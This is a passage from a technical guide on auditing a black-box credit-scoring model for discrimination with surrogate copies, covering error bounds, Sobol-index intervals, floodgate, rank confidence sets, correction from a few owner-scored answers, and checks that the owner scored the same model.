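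Matching pairs are hard to find when there are many inputs. Among 10,000 applicants there are about 50 million pairs, and 25 million of them differ in gender if half the applicants are women. Suppose the auditor divides each of the other four inputs into ten equally common, independent bands. That gives 10,000 combinations of bands, so about 2,500 of the 25 million pairs match on all four inputs. With 20 other inputs there are 10²⁰ combinations, and the auditor should expect no matching pairs. Correlated inputs leave more matches because applicants cluster in fewer combinations.

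Matching applicants within wide bands leaves differences in their other inputs. If the auditor counts two applicants as having the same experience when they are up to 0.1 standard deviations apart, that gap can make their scores differ by up to 0.1, and the auditor could mistake this for an effect of age. The auditor can use the copy to estimate the score difference due to experience and subtract it. This reintroduces the copy's error, but only over a small change in experience.

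Matched pairs also cover only the applicants who have a match. A penalty for women in their first year of work goes undetected if no first-year woman in the records has a male counterpart. Unrecorded inputs are a worse problem, because matched applicants can still differ in them. In the earlier example of missing savings, applicants matched on everything recorded except age usually differ in savings too, so their scores would seem to confirm the copy's mistake about age.

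### Applicants who match on every input

If the records are complete and the black box is deterministic, two applicants who match on every recorded input, including the one under study, must have identical scores. If their scores differ, the records are incomplete or the black box is not deterministic. Half the mean squared difference in scores across all matching pairs estimates the variance that no function of the recorded inputs can explain.

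In the savings example, this figure would equal the linear copy's mean squared error, so the auditor would know that a more flexible copy can't do better. Unlike Tan and colleagues' test for missing inputs, this one doesn't require real outcomes, so it can detect an unrecorded input that predicts nothing about the applicant.

Two applicants with identical records may also get different scores because the owner updated the model between the two dates, because the records round an income that the model uses in full, or because the model adds random noise. Comparing only pairs scored in the same month would remove most of the effect of updates. Finding no difference is weak evidence against a missing input if the records contain only a few identical pairs, or if people who match on every recorded input also tend to match on the missing one.

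### Distance from the nearest record

Most altered applicants have no exact match in the records, but the auditor can measure how far each one lies from the nearest recorded applicant. This requires putting the inputs on a common scale, such as standard deviations, and the choice of scale affects the distances. If the auditor also knows how fast the black box's output can change as the inputs change, they can use the distance to calculate an upper limit on the copy's error.

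Let x be the nearest record, x′ the altered applicant and d the distance between them. Suppose the black box's output changes by at most K_f per unit of distance and the copy's by at most K_g. Then

|e(x′)| ≤ |e(x)| + (K_f + K_g) × d.

The auditor can do better by running the copy on x′, which removes the need for K_g:

|e(x′)| ≤ |g(x′) − f(x)| + K_f × d.

In the example of experience and age, suppose an altered applicant's experience is 1 standard deviation above average and their age is 1 below, while the nearest record is 0.5 above and 0.5 below, at a distance of 0.71. The residual at that record is 0.6, K_f is 1 and K_g is 0.72. The first formula limits the error to 1.82 and the second to 1.41, while the actual error is 1.2. All three numbers exceed the standard deviation of the black box's scores, which is 1, so the auditor should not rely on the copy's score for this applicant. The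 auditor can average the squared limits over all the altered applicants and take the square root to get a limit on the copy's RMSE for them, then use it to work out how wrong each influence may be.

The value of K_f is an assumption. K_f is at least as large as the steepest change between any two recorded applicants, but the black box's output could change faster where there are no records. A model with a sharp cut-off has no finite K_f. For example, if the lender takes 20 points off everyone with an income below 30,000, two applicants whose incomes differ by a single unit can have scores 20 points apart. The owner could state a limit, but the auditor could not verify it.

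The distances are useful even without a value for K_f. The auditor can find the distance within which 99 per cent of held-out applicants have a neighbour in the fitting data, and report the share of altered applicants whose nearest neighbour is farther away than that. If that share is large, the influence depends mainly on extrapolation.

### Error bounds and the bootstrap

Janon and colleagues developed a method for simulations that converts a limit on each output's error into an interval for a Sobol index. They draw many pairs of cases that share only the value of the input under study, and plot the output for one member of each pair against the output for the other. The slope of the best-fitting line estimates that input's index.

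If the copy's error on a case is at most ε, the true point lies in a rectangle around the point given by the copy's outputs. Janon and colleagues derive lower and upper limits on the slope that hold wherever the true points lie in their rectangles. They then resample the pairs with replacement (the bootstrap) and recompute both limits each time. The interval runs from a low percentile of the lower limit to a high percentile of the upper one, so it accounts for both the copy's error and the sampling error from using a finite number of pairs.

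One test of the method used a fluid-flow equation with two uncertain inputs. The 95 per cent intervals for the indices were 0.066 to 0.094 for viscosity and 0.914 to 0.926 for the starting state. A much longer computation with the original simulation put the true indices near 0.082 and 0.918. Computing the intervals took 52 seconds with the copy, compared with 308 seconds for intervals of the same width with the original.

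If no equation gives ε, the auditor could use the distance limit, but the interval would be only as trustworthy as the assumed K_f. The method also fails if the errors are so large that the rectangles do not usefully limit the slope.

An interval computed by resampling only the copy's outputs does not account for the copy's error, ε. Janon and colleagues, in their paper on two estimators of Sobol indices, show that such an interval is generally valid for the true index only if the variance of that error is small compared with 1/N, where N is the number of pairs. With an R² of 0.99, the residual has a hundredth of the black box's variance, so the interval is already unreliable with a few hundred pairs.

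### Gaussian process copies

A copy made with a Gaussian process comes with an estimate of its own error. The Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that all pass through the recorded scores. The average of these functions serves as the copy, and their spread indicates how uncertain the copy is. The spread is small near the records and larger farther away.

Marrel, Iooss and colleagues (2008), in *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel*, use the spread to build an interval for each input's Sobol index. They draw a function from the distribution, average it over all the other inputs, take the variance of the resulting curve, and divide that by the expected total variance. They repeat this many times and take the middle 90 per cent of the resulting values as the interval.

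The intervals were tested on an artificial function of five inputs with known indices. Copies were fitted to samples of between 20 and 50 runs, and the test was repeated 100 times at each sample size to count how often the 90 per cent interval contained the true index.

| Input | True index | Average estimate | Intervals containing the true index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7164 | 0.7341 | 93.8 |
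| 2 | 0.1791 | 0.1574 | 93.7 |
| 3 | 0.0237 | 0.0242 | 58.3 |
| 4 | 0.0072 | 0.0156 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0160 | 6.7 |

(The coefficients in their text would make the largest index about 0.48, but the estimates fit the indices in the table.)

The intervals are accurate for the two leading inputs but very inaccurate for the last one. The functions in the distribution all vary slightly along every input, even one that the black box ignores. An index is a variance, so these variations can't cancel out, and they push the estimate above zero. On a second test function, whose third input has an index of exactly zero, the intervals for that input stayed inaccurate however many runs the copy had.

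This is a serious weakness in an audit of discrimination. A protected attribute in a fair model has an index at or near zero, but the interval would probably exclude zero. The auditor would then report that the lender uses gender when it doesn't.

Removing unimportant inputs before fitting avoids this bias but leaves the removed inputs without intervals. Marrel and colleagues also studied a simulation of radioactive strontium spreading through groundwater, with 20 inputs and 300 runs. A selection step removed 17 of the inputs, and the copy had an R² of 0.92. An auditor who followed this procedure might have nothing to report about gender.

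The method assumes that the inputs are independent, that the records are complete, and that the black box varies about as smoothly in one region as in another. A scoring model with cut-offs violates the last assumption. Computing time is another limit, because the number of integrals grows with the number of inputs times the square of the number of records. With 5 inputs and 10,000 records, the method needs on the order of 500 million integrals.

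### Floodgate

Zhang and Janson's method, floodgate, gives a lower confidence limit on an input's importance that is valid however inaccurate the copy is, but a bad copy makes the limit too low to be useful.

Let Δf and Δg be the changes in the black box and the copy when the auditor redraws input j from people who match the applicant on the other inputs. Let C_j be the conditional influence, the root mean square of such changes. The mean product of two quantities can't exceed the product of their root mean squares (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

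C_j(f) ≥ mean of (Δf × Δg) / C_j(g).

The auditor can't observe Δf, because the records lack a score for the altered applicant. But the mean product can be rewritten as

mean of (Δf × Δg) = 2 × mean of f(x) × (g(x) − ḡ(x)),

where ḡ(x) is the copy's average output over all the redraws for applicant x. The right-hand side uses the black box's output only for recorded applicants.

To compute the limit, the auditor fits the copy on one part of the records and uses the other part, with n applicants, for two quantities. R is f(x) × (g(x) − ḡ(x)), and V is the variance of the copy's output over the redraws for that applicant. With R̄ and V̄ as their averages, the lower limit is

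R̄/√V̄ − z × s/√n,

or zero if this is negative. Here z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence, and

s² = (1/V̄) × [(R̄/2V̄)² × Var(V) + Var(R) − (R̄/V̄) × Cov(R, V)].

Zhang and Janson's measure of importance is C_j(f)/√2, so multiplying the limit by √2 converts it to a limit on influence. The next table shows the converted limit for the copy that wrongly ranks age above experience.

| | Experience | Age |
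|---|---|---|
| Conditional influence in copy | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Mean of Δf × Δg | 0.078 | 0 |
| Limit with unlimited records | 0.44 | 0 |
| Typical 95% limit with 5,000 held-out records | 0.41 | 0 |
| Conditional influence in black box | 0.44 | 0 |

The limit is almost exactly right although the copy ranks the inputs in the wrong order. Multiplying the copy's dependence on an input by a positive constant doesn't affect the limit, and neither does adding any function of the other inputs. A linear copy therefore needs only the right sign on its coefficient for experience. More generally, the limit falls short of the true value by an amount that depends on the copy's mean squared error, while Panin's limits depend on the square root of that error, which is much larger when the copy is good.

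The lower limit is zero if the copy ignores the input. It is also zero for the additive copy in the earlier example of gender and length of service, and adding a term for gender alone would not change that. Zero is a valid limit in both cases, but it isn't evidence that the black box ignores gender.

Floodgate replaces assumptions about the black box with the assumption that the auditor knows how input j is distributed given the other inputs. For gender, this is the probability that an applicant is a woman, given the rest of the form. The auditor can estimate it from the records, or from any similar population, without scores.

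An error in this distribution can invalidate the limit. If the auditor redrew age from all applicants, ignoring its relation to experience, the limit for age would be 1.34 instead of 0. If the auditor assumed a correlation of 0.90 when it is 0.95, the limit would be 0.16. Zhang and Janson allow the auditor to subtract the copy's average, ḡ(x), from the recorded score before computing R. In this example, that reduces the false limit from 0.16 to 0.01, so the auditor should always subtract it.

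### An upper limit from a copy fitted without the input

Zhang and Janson also give an upper limit on an input's influence, which the auditor can compute without knowing how the inputs are distributed. The auditor fits a copy without input j and measures its RMSE on held-out records. If the black box is deterministic and the records are complete, the conditional influence of input j is at most √2 times that RMSE, apart from sampling error. The limit still holds if the copy is poor, but it is higher than it needs to be.

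In the example, a copy fitted to experience alone reproduces the black box exactly, so the upper limit for age is zero. The auditor can conclude that experience matters and age doesn't, at least among people like those in the records.

The limit is less helpful when the copy fits imperfectly. If a copy without gender has an RMSE of 2.6 points, gender's conditional influence could be as high as 3.7 points. To show that the influence is below 1 point, the auditor needs an RMSE below 0.71. For scores with a standard deviation of 15, that means an R² above about 0.998.

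Missing inputs raise the upper limit permanently, because that limit includes all the variance that the recorded inputs can't explain. Zhang and Janson prove that no method can avoid this without further assumptions about how the output depends on the inputs.

Both limits concern dependence within the recorded population, so they do not cover a rule that affects nobody in the records. They also do not show which inputs the black box uses if the records are incomplete. In the savings example, floodgate would give age a limit near 1.7.

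### Importance as a loss of fit

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, estimate the importance itself instead of a limit on it. They define it as

ψ_j = (R² of the best predictor with all inputs) − (R² of the best predictor without input j).

The best predictor is the one an analyst would find with unlimited data and any type of model. For yes-or-no decisions, classification accuracy can replace R². If the records are complete and the black box is deterministic, ψ_j is half the squared conditional influence divided by the variance of the scores. In the savings example, ψ for age is 0.49 − 0.20 = 0.29.

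The auditor fits one copy with the input and one without it, then subtracts their R² values. Williamson and colleagues show that this difference doesn't need a correction for the models' bias, though estimates that depend on flexible fitted models usually do. The best predictor has the highest possible R², so a small error in the copy lowers R² only in proportion to the square of the error. If the copy's distance from the best predictor shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records, the bias is negligible compared with the sampling error, and ordinary confidence intervals apply. For 10,000 records, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, so as a rough guide the copy's R² should be well within 0.01 of the highest possible value.

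The auditor can't verify that condition from the fit alone. In the example of gender and length of service, additive copies with and without gender have the same R², so the estimate of ψ is zero with a narrow interval, although the true value is 0.08. Floodgate also gives zero in that case, but as a lower limit, which is still correct. An auditor who can model the inputs well should prefer floodgate and the upper limit, and use the estimate of ψ when the copies are flexible and their fit has stopped improving.

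Inputs with no importance also cause trouble here. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier intervals did not handle such inputs well, and the 2020 paper adds a separate test of whether an input's importance is zero. For a protected attribute, the auditor should use that test instead of only checking whether the interval includes zero.

### Artificial black boxes

An auditor can also test the whole procedure on models whose true ranking of inputs is known. The auditor writes a formula, applies it to the recorded inputs to produce artificial scores, fits a copy exactly as for the real black box, and ranks the inputs. Because the auditor can run the formula on any altered applicant, they can compute the true ranking and compare it with the copy's. Using the recorded inputs keeps their actual correlations and gaps, whereas Adebayo's test used independent artificial inputs.

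Suppose the auditor uses ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5, and the records contain experience, age and an unrelated input, debt, all with variance 1. The artificial black boxes are f = experience + c × debt for four values of c. Age has no effect in any of them, so the true order is always experience, debt, age. With plenty of records, the results are:

| c | R² of copy | Coefficients in copy (experience, debt, age) | Reversed pairs |
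|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.44, 0.13, 0.35 | debt and age |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.44, 0.27, 0.35 | debt and age |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.35 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.44, 0.53, 0.35 | experience and debt |

Three of the twelve pairs come out in the wrong order. Neither R² nor the size of the gap between two coefficients reliably identifies these reversals. The copy with the highest R² has a reversal, while one with a lower R² has none. With a gap of about 0.09, the order is right for experience and age in all four copies but wrong for two other pairs. An auditor with these results should choose a different kind of copy before ranking the real model's inputs.

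The artificial models should be about as hard to copy as the real one. If the copies have an R² of 0.999 on the artificial scores but 0.95 on the real ones, the test is too easy, and the auditor can add cut-offs and interactions to the artificial models until the R² values match. The auditor can also leave an input out of the copy's data to see how the ranking changes when the records are incomplete. At least one artificial model should include a small effect of the protected attribute and another should include none, to show how often the procedure misses a real effect or reports a false one.

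The same approach can test any of the intervals above. Marrel and colleagues used it to find that their own intervals fail near zero. But a good result is no guarantee, because the reversal rate applies only to the formulas the auditor chose, and the real black box may contain something those formulas lack.

### Confidence sets for ranks

Once each input has an interval, the auditor can work out which places it could occupy. An input's best possible place is one more than the number of inputs whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible place is the total number of inputs minus the number whose intervals lie entirely below. The earlier ranges for the lender's five inputs, from a copy with an R² of 0.99, give these results:

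| Input | Range of index | Possible places |
|---|---|---|
| missed payments | 0.431–0.630 | 1 |
| income | 0.212–0.394 | 2 |
| debt | 0.073–0.208 | 3 or 4 |
| gender | 0.007–0.078 | 3 to 5 |
| years in job | 0–0.026 | 4 or 5 |

These ranges treat R² as exact. When the intervals come from a sample, all of them must be right for the places to be right. Five 99 per cent confidence intervals give at least 95 per cent confidence in the whole table, because their chances of error add up to at most 5 per cent.

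Marrel and colleagues are less strict. In the groundwater study, their 90 per cent intervals were 0.562 to 0.825 for the leading input, 0.100 to 0.170 for the next and 0.046 to 0.112 for the last. They consider the order well determined because the overlap is very small. The rule above would leave the order of the second and third inputs undecided. The confidence that all three intervals are correct at once is also guaranteed only to be at least 70 per cent.

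The order of two inputs can be clear even when their intervals overlap. If the errors in their estimated influences tend to rise and fall together, an interval for the difference can be narrower than the separate intervals suggest. With five inputs there are ten differences, so the interval for each needs 99.5 per cent confidence for an overall level of 95 per cent.

A report should distinguish ties from unresolved pairs. Two inputs are tied if the auditor has evidence that their influences are nearly equal, and unresolved if the auditor can't determine from the records which has more influence. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor decides in advance what difference in influence is too small to matter, for example 1 point on the lender's scale.

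| Interval for the influence of A minus that of B | Finding |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 4 points | A ranks above B |
| −0.6 to 0.8 points | A and B are tied |
| −2 to 3 points | unresolved |

The auditor should not use the copy's own estimates to break a tie or settle an unresolved pair. For the lender, the auditor would report the places gender could hold in the ranking and the range of its influence in points, and state beside these figures that they depend on the inputs being independent and the records complete.

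## Checks that use a few answers from the original model

An auditor who can't query the black box freely may still obtain a few hundred answers from it. The owner may agree to score one batch of altered applicants, or a court or regulator may order it to. The auditor can then measure the copy's error on those applicants and use it to correct the estimate of each input's influence. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, by contrast, the auditor could query the models at will.

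### Correcting the copy's influences

Take a recorded applicant, x, and redraw input j to get x′. Δf and Δg are again the resulting changes in the black box and the copy. The auditor runs the copy on a large number of such pairs, N, and the owner scores a random n of them. The estimate of the squared influence is

mean of (Δg)² over all N pairs + mean of ((Δf)² − (Δg)²) over the n scored pairs.

The records already contain f(x), so the owner has to score only x′, and 100 pairs cost 100 answers.

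On average, the first term equals I_j(g)² and the second equals I_j(f)² − I_j(g)². They add up to I_j(f)², so the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the copy is. Unbiasedness requires the scored pairs to come from the same distribution as the rest, and the auditor to finish fitting the copy before seeing the answers.

In the earlier example, the black box scores applicants on experience alone, and the copy 0.4 x₁ + 0.6 x₂ ranks age first. The next table shows the average results from 100 scored pairs per input if the inputs are normally distributed. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the estimate.

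| Mean squared change | Experience | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Average correction | +1.68 | −0.72 |
| Corrected estimate | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard error of corrected estimate | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Standard error without the copy | 0.28 | 0 |

The correction restores the right ranking of the inputs. In a single audit, the estimate for age may be slightly negative. A mean square cannot be negative, so the auditor should report the estimate as zero.

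The last row gives the error if the auditor ignores the copy and averages (Δf)² over the scored pairs. For experience, the error is only slightly larger than when the copy is used. It is smaller for age, because changing age never changes the black box's score but does change the copy's, which adds noise. A poor copy therefore adds little information beyond the black box's answers and can make the estimate less precise.

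A good copy helps much more. Suppose the lender's copy makes every effect 10 per cent too small, which corresponds to an R² of 0.99. If the effects are linear, half the applicants are women and the other inputs are normally distributed, 100 pairs per input give these standard errors:

| Input | True squared influence | Standard error without the copy | Standard error with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
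| missed payments | 144 | 20 | 3.9 |
| income | 81 | 11 | 2.2 |
| debt | 36 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| gender | 9 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| years in job | 1 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Using the copy cuts each standard error to about a fifth, a reduction that would otherwise require 28 times as many answers. Even without the copy, 500 answers are enough to separate gender from years in the job, a comparison for which the 2E rule needed an R² above 0.9998. Missed payments and income are the hardest pair to separate without the copy. Their squared influences differ by 63, with a standard error of 23, so the 99.5 per cent interval needed for ten comparisons would just include zero. With the copy, the intervals for all ten comparisons exclude zero.

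### Errors that the records can't reveal

The scored answers also reveal errors that every check based on the records alone can miss. In the example of gender and length of service, the additive copy gave gender no influence, but changing the gender on any applicant's form moves the black box's score by about 8.5 points. A single answer would be enough to show the mistake.

The same applies to missing inputs if the owner changes one entry in the applicant's complete file. In the savings example, the black box doesn't use age, but the copy gives it a mean squared change of 2.88. If the owner changed the applicant's age but not their savings, the score would stay the same. With 100 such answers, the corrected estimate for age is zero on average, with a standard error of 0.41.

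The auditor therefore has to identify applicants by file number instead of sending only the recorded columns. Otherwise the owner must fill in the savings, and the value it chooses affects the answer. The auditor should also specify in the request whether the owner is to recalculate inputs that depend on age, such as years until retirement. If the owner recalculates them, the answer includes their effect; otherwise they may not match the age in the file.

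An auditor can also use the answers to test the copy's fidelity on altered applicants. With experience and age redrawn independently, E would be about 0.85, which makes Panin's limit too wide to determine the ranking. The answers are more useful in the correction, which estimates each influence directly.

### Multifidelity estimation and prediction-powered inference

Engineers use a similar correction when a simulation is too slow to run thousands of times. They call it multifidelity estimation because it combines an accurate model with a faster, rougher one. In *Multifidelity variance reduction for pick-freeze Sobol index estimation*, Janon (2013) computes a Sobol index from many runs of the fast model, then adds the difference between the two models' indices, estimated from fewer runs of both.

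Janon tests this on a simulation that prices a stock option, with a faster version that uses half as many random price paths. Janon reports that the method more than halves the computation needed for a 95 per cent interval, but that figure depends on an error in the formula for the amount of computation. The interval allows for errors in both terms, and their probabilities should add up to 5 per cent, but the formula makes them add up to 95. With the correct total, the published variances imply that the method needs more than four times as much computation as using the original alone.

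The faster simulation still takes half as much computation as the original, which is a lot by an auditor's standards, while a fitted copy takes almost none. With a fitted copy and the same variances, the method would need only about a third as many runs of the original.

Qian, Peherstorfer and colleagues (2018), in *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation of Variance and Sensitivity Indices*, extended the approach to total-effect indices. They report speedups of up to tenfold on the Ishigami function and a simulation of a chemical reaction with heat and fluid flow. In their tests, the method gave a definite ranking of the inputs where sampling the original model alone did not. *Global sensitivity analysis with multifidelity Monte Carlo and polynomial chaos expansion* (2024) applies the method to blood flow in the carotid artery and notes that each sample takes d + 2 model evaluations for d inputs.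 With the lender's five inputs, each sample would take seven evaluations. An auditor who wants only total effects and already has the applicant's recorded score needs five.

Statisticians developed a more general version for cases where a few measurements accompany many machine predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average by taking the mean prediction and subtracting the mean prediction error on the measured cases. Survey researchers know this as the difference estimator. To apply it to influence, the auditor treats (Δf)² as the measurement and (Δg)² as the prediction. The 95 per cent interval is then

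estimate ± 1.96 × √(s_d²/n + s_g²/N),

where s_d is the standard deviation of (Δf)² − (Δg)² over the scored pairs and s_g is that of (Δg)² over all pairs. In the example, with a very large N, the interval for experience is typically about 1.5 to 2.5, and that for age about −0.2 to 0.2. The method makes no assumption about how the predictor works. This form of the interval does rely on a large enough n, and a few very large changes can make it unreliable.

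A poor predictor can make the interval wider than the one from the measurements alone, as it did for age. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this with a weight, λ. In an audit, the estimate becomes

mean of (Δf)² over the n pairs + λ × (mean of (Δg)² over the N pairs − mean of (Δg)² over the n pairs).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the copy. When N is much larger than n, the best λ is the covariance of (Δf)² and (Δg)² divided by the variance of (Δg)². This is 6.25 for experience and 0 for age.

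With these weights, both standard errors in the example fall almost to zero, but only because both models are linear, so the copy's squared change for experience is always 0.16 times the black box's. The squared changes of real models are rarely so closely proportional, and the auditor has to estimate λ from the scored pairs. The weighted estimate should be at least about as precise as either alternative when there are enough pairs, but with only ten or twenty, error in λ could cancel the benefit.

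### Using the same answers to improve the copy

The auditor may also want to add the new answers to the records and refit the copy. But if the auditor has already fitted the copy to those answers, its errors on them will be too small, and so will any correction based on those errors.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, show how serious this can be for Shapley values. They query the black box on mixtures of the case being explained and a baseline case, fit a copy to the answers, and compute the copy's Shapley values. They then add an estimate of the Shapley values of the residual, which is the black box's output minus the copy's. The true Shapley values of the copy and the residual sum exactly to those of the black box because Shapley values are linear in the model's output. Squared influences are not linear,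 so the earlier formula subtracts one squared change from the other instead of squaring the change in the residual. When they fit a linear copy and correct it with the same answers, the correction is always zero.

Their remedy is cross-fitting. An auditor with 100 answers could split them into ten groups of ten. For each group, the auditor would fit a copy to the other 90 answers and correct it with the ten left out. The average of the ten results is unbiased, and every answer is used for both fitting and correction. For copies made of decision trees, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of 112 tests, and the error without it was typically 1.8 times as large. For linear copies, it made little difference. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, also report that a cross-fitted method gives more precise results than setting aside some of the measurements to train the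 predictor.

With 40 queries per input, the tree-based version estimated Shapley values with an average error 3.4 times lower than the best earlier method's across eight data sets. But for data sets with 30 or more inputs, the black box was itself a random forest, which should be relatively easy for a tree-based copy to reproduce. With few queries, the tree-based version did worse than Kernel SHAP, a standard method based on linear regression. Forty queries per input is also too many for an auditor who can make only a few queries, since a model with 30 inputs would need 1,200 answers to explain one applicant's score. For the lender's five inputs, the auditor doesn't need a copy, because scoring all 2⁵ = 32 mixtures of an applicant and a baseline case gives the exact Shapley values.

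### Which pairs to send

An auditor who can get only a limited number of answers from the original model should use them on questions that the records don't settle. For a copy with an R² of 0.99, the earlier limits showed that missed payments ranked first and income second, but not how gender ranked relative to debt or years in the job. If those limits apply, the auditor can divide 500 answers among gender, debt and years in the job, and use none on the other two inputs.

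For an input with two values, the auditor should switch the value instead of redrawing it. If half the applicants are women, a redraw returns the same gender half the time, which wastes an answer from the original model. With this even split, half the mean squared change from switching estimates the same influence as redrawing.

The auditor should oversample altered applicants that are far from the records, because the copy's errors are probably larger there. Suppose 20 per cent of the altered applicants are far from any record, and the difference between the squared changes has a standard deviation of 10 among them and 1 among the rest. If the auditor sends 20 far pairs and 80 near ones to the original model, the standard error is 0.46. With 71 far pairs and 29 near ones, it falls to 0.28. Reaching 0.28 with the original split would take about 265 pairs.

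The auditor must then average each group separately and combine the averages in the proportions 20 to 80, because a simple average would give the far group too much weight. More generally, if random perturbation would produce a pair with probability p but the auditor selects it with probability q, the auditor must weight its difference by p/q. The auditor must still score some near pairs, since a group with no scored pairs gets no correction.

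*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents EASE, a method that automates this choice for Shapley values and related measures. EASE uses a first batch of answers to fit a copy and find where its residuals matter most, then draws the second batch mainly from there. It weights the answers to keep the estimate unbiased. In the paper's experiments, EASE had lower error than existing methods with the same number of queries. An auditor could do the same if the owner agrees to two batches.

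A small batch of random switches can easily miss a rule that affects few applicants. In the earlier case, the model takes 10 points off the scores of women in their first year in a job, who make up 5 per cent of applicants. If there are as many first-year men, switching gender changes the score for 10 per cent of applicants, and the chance that none of 30 random switches changes a score is about 4 per cent. For a rule that affects 1 per cent of applicants, the chance that none of 100 random switches changes a score is more than a third. The estimate and its standard error could then both be zero, so the auditor should add an upper limit on the share of applicants such a rule could affect. If none of 100 random switches changes a score, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that switching gender would change the scores of at most 3 per cent of applicants.

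### Who can require the answers

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission order very large online platforms and search engines to explain their databases and algorithms and give access to them. That power seems broad enough to include ordering a platform to score a batch of chosen inputs. The Act also lets approved researchers request data for studies of systemic risks, but it doesn't clearly oblige a platform to run new inputs for them. Neither provision covers a bank's scoring model.

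The AI Act is closer to the lender's case because it classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether a high-risk system has violated fundamental rights, a public body that protects those rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. A batch of altered applicants would suit this test well. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply to credit scoring, so this route isn't fully available.

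In a US federal civil lawsuit, a party can ask to test or sample the other side's electronic information, and a judge can decide disputes over the request. A plaintiff could use this rule to seek scores for altered applicants, though the owner would probably object that the model is a trade secret.

### Whether the owner scored the right model

All these estimates assume that the same model produced the records and scores the batch. The owner may have updated the model since, or may deliberately use a more favourable version for the audit. An update distorts the estimates even if the owner is honest, because the auditor takes f(x) from the records and f(x′) from the new answers. If the new version scores everyone 5 points higher, every input, including those the model ignores, will seem to have an influence of at least 5 points.

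The auditor can include unaltered applicants in the batch to check whether the model still gives them their recorded scores. If the new scores of 60 randomly chosen applicants all match the records, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 5 per cent of the recorded scores would differ under the model that scored the batch. If any differ, the owner should score both the unaltered and the altered applicant in each pair with the same version of the model, which doubles the number of answers.

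Matching scores don't rule out deliberate deception. The owner could look up the recorded applicants, return their old scores, and use a different model for the altered applicants. An independent expert can make this harder by running the batch on the owner's premises and comparing a digital fingerprint of the model file with that of the file in live use. The expert also has to check the code around the model, because a rule that adjusts the model's scores would not appear in the model file.
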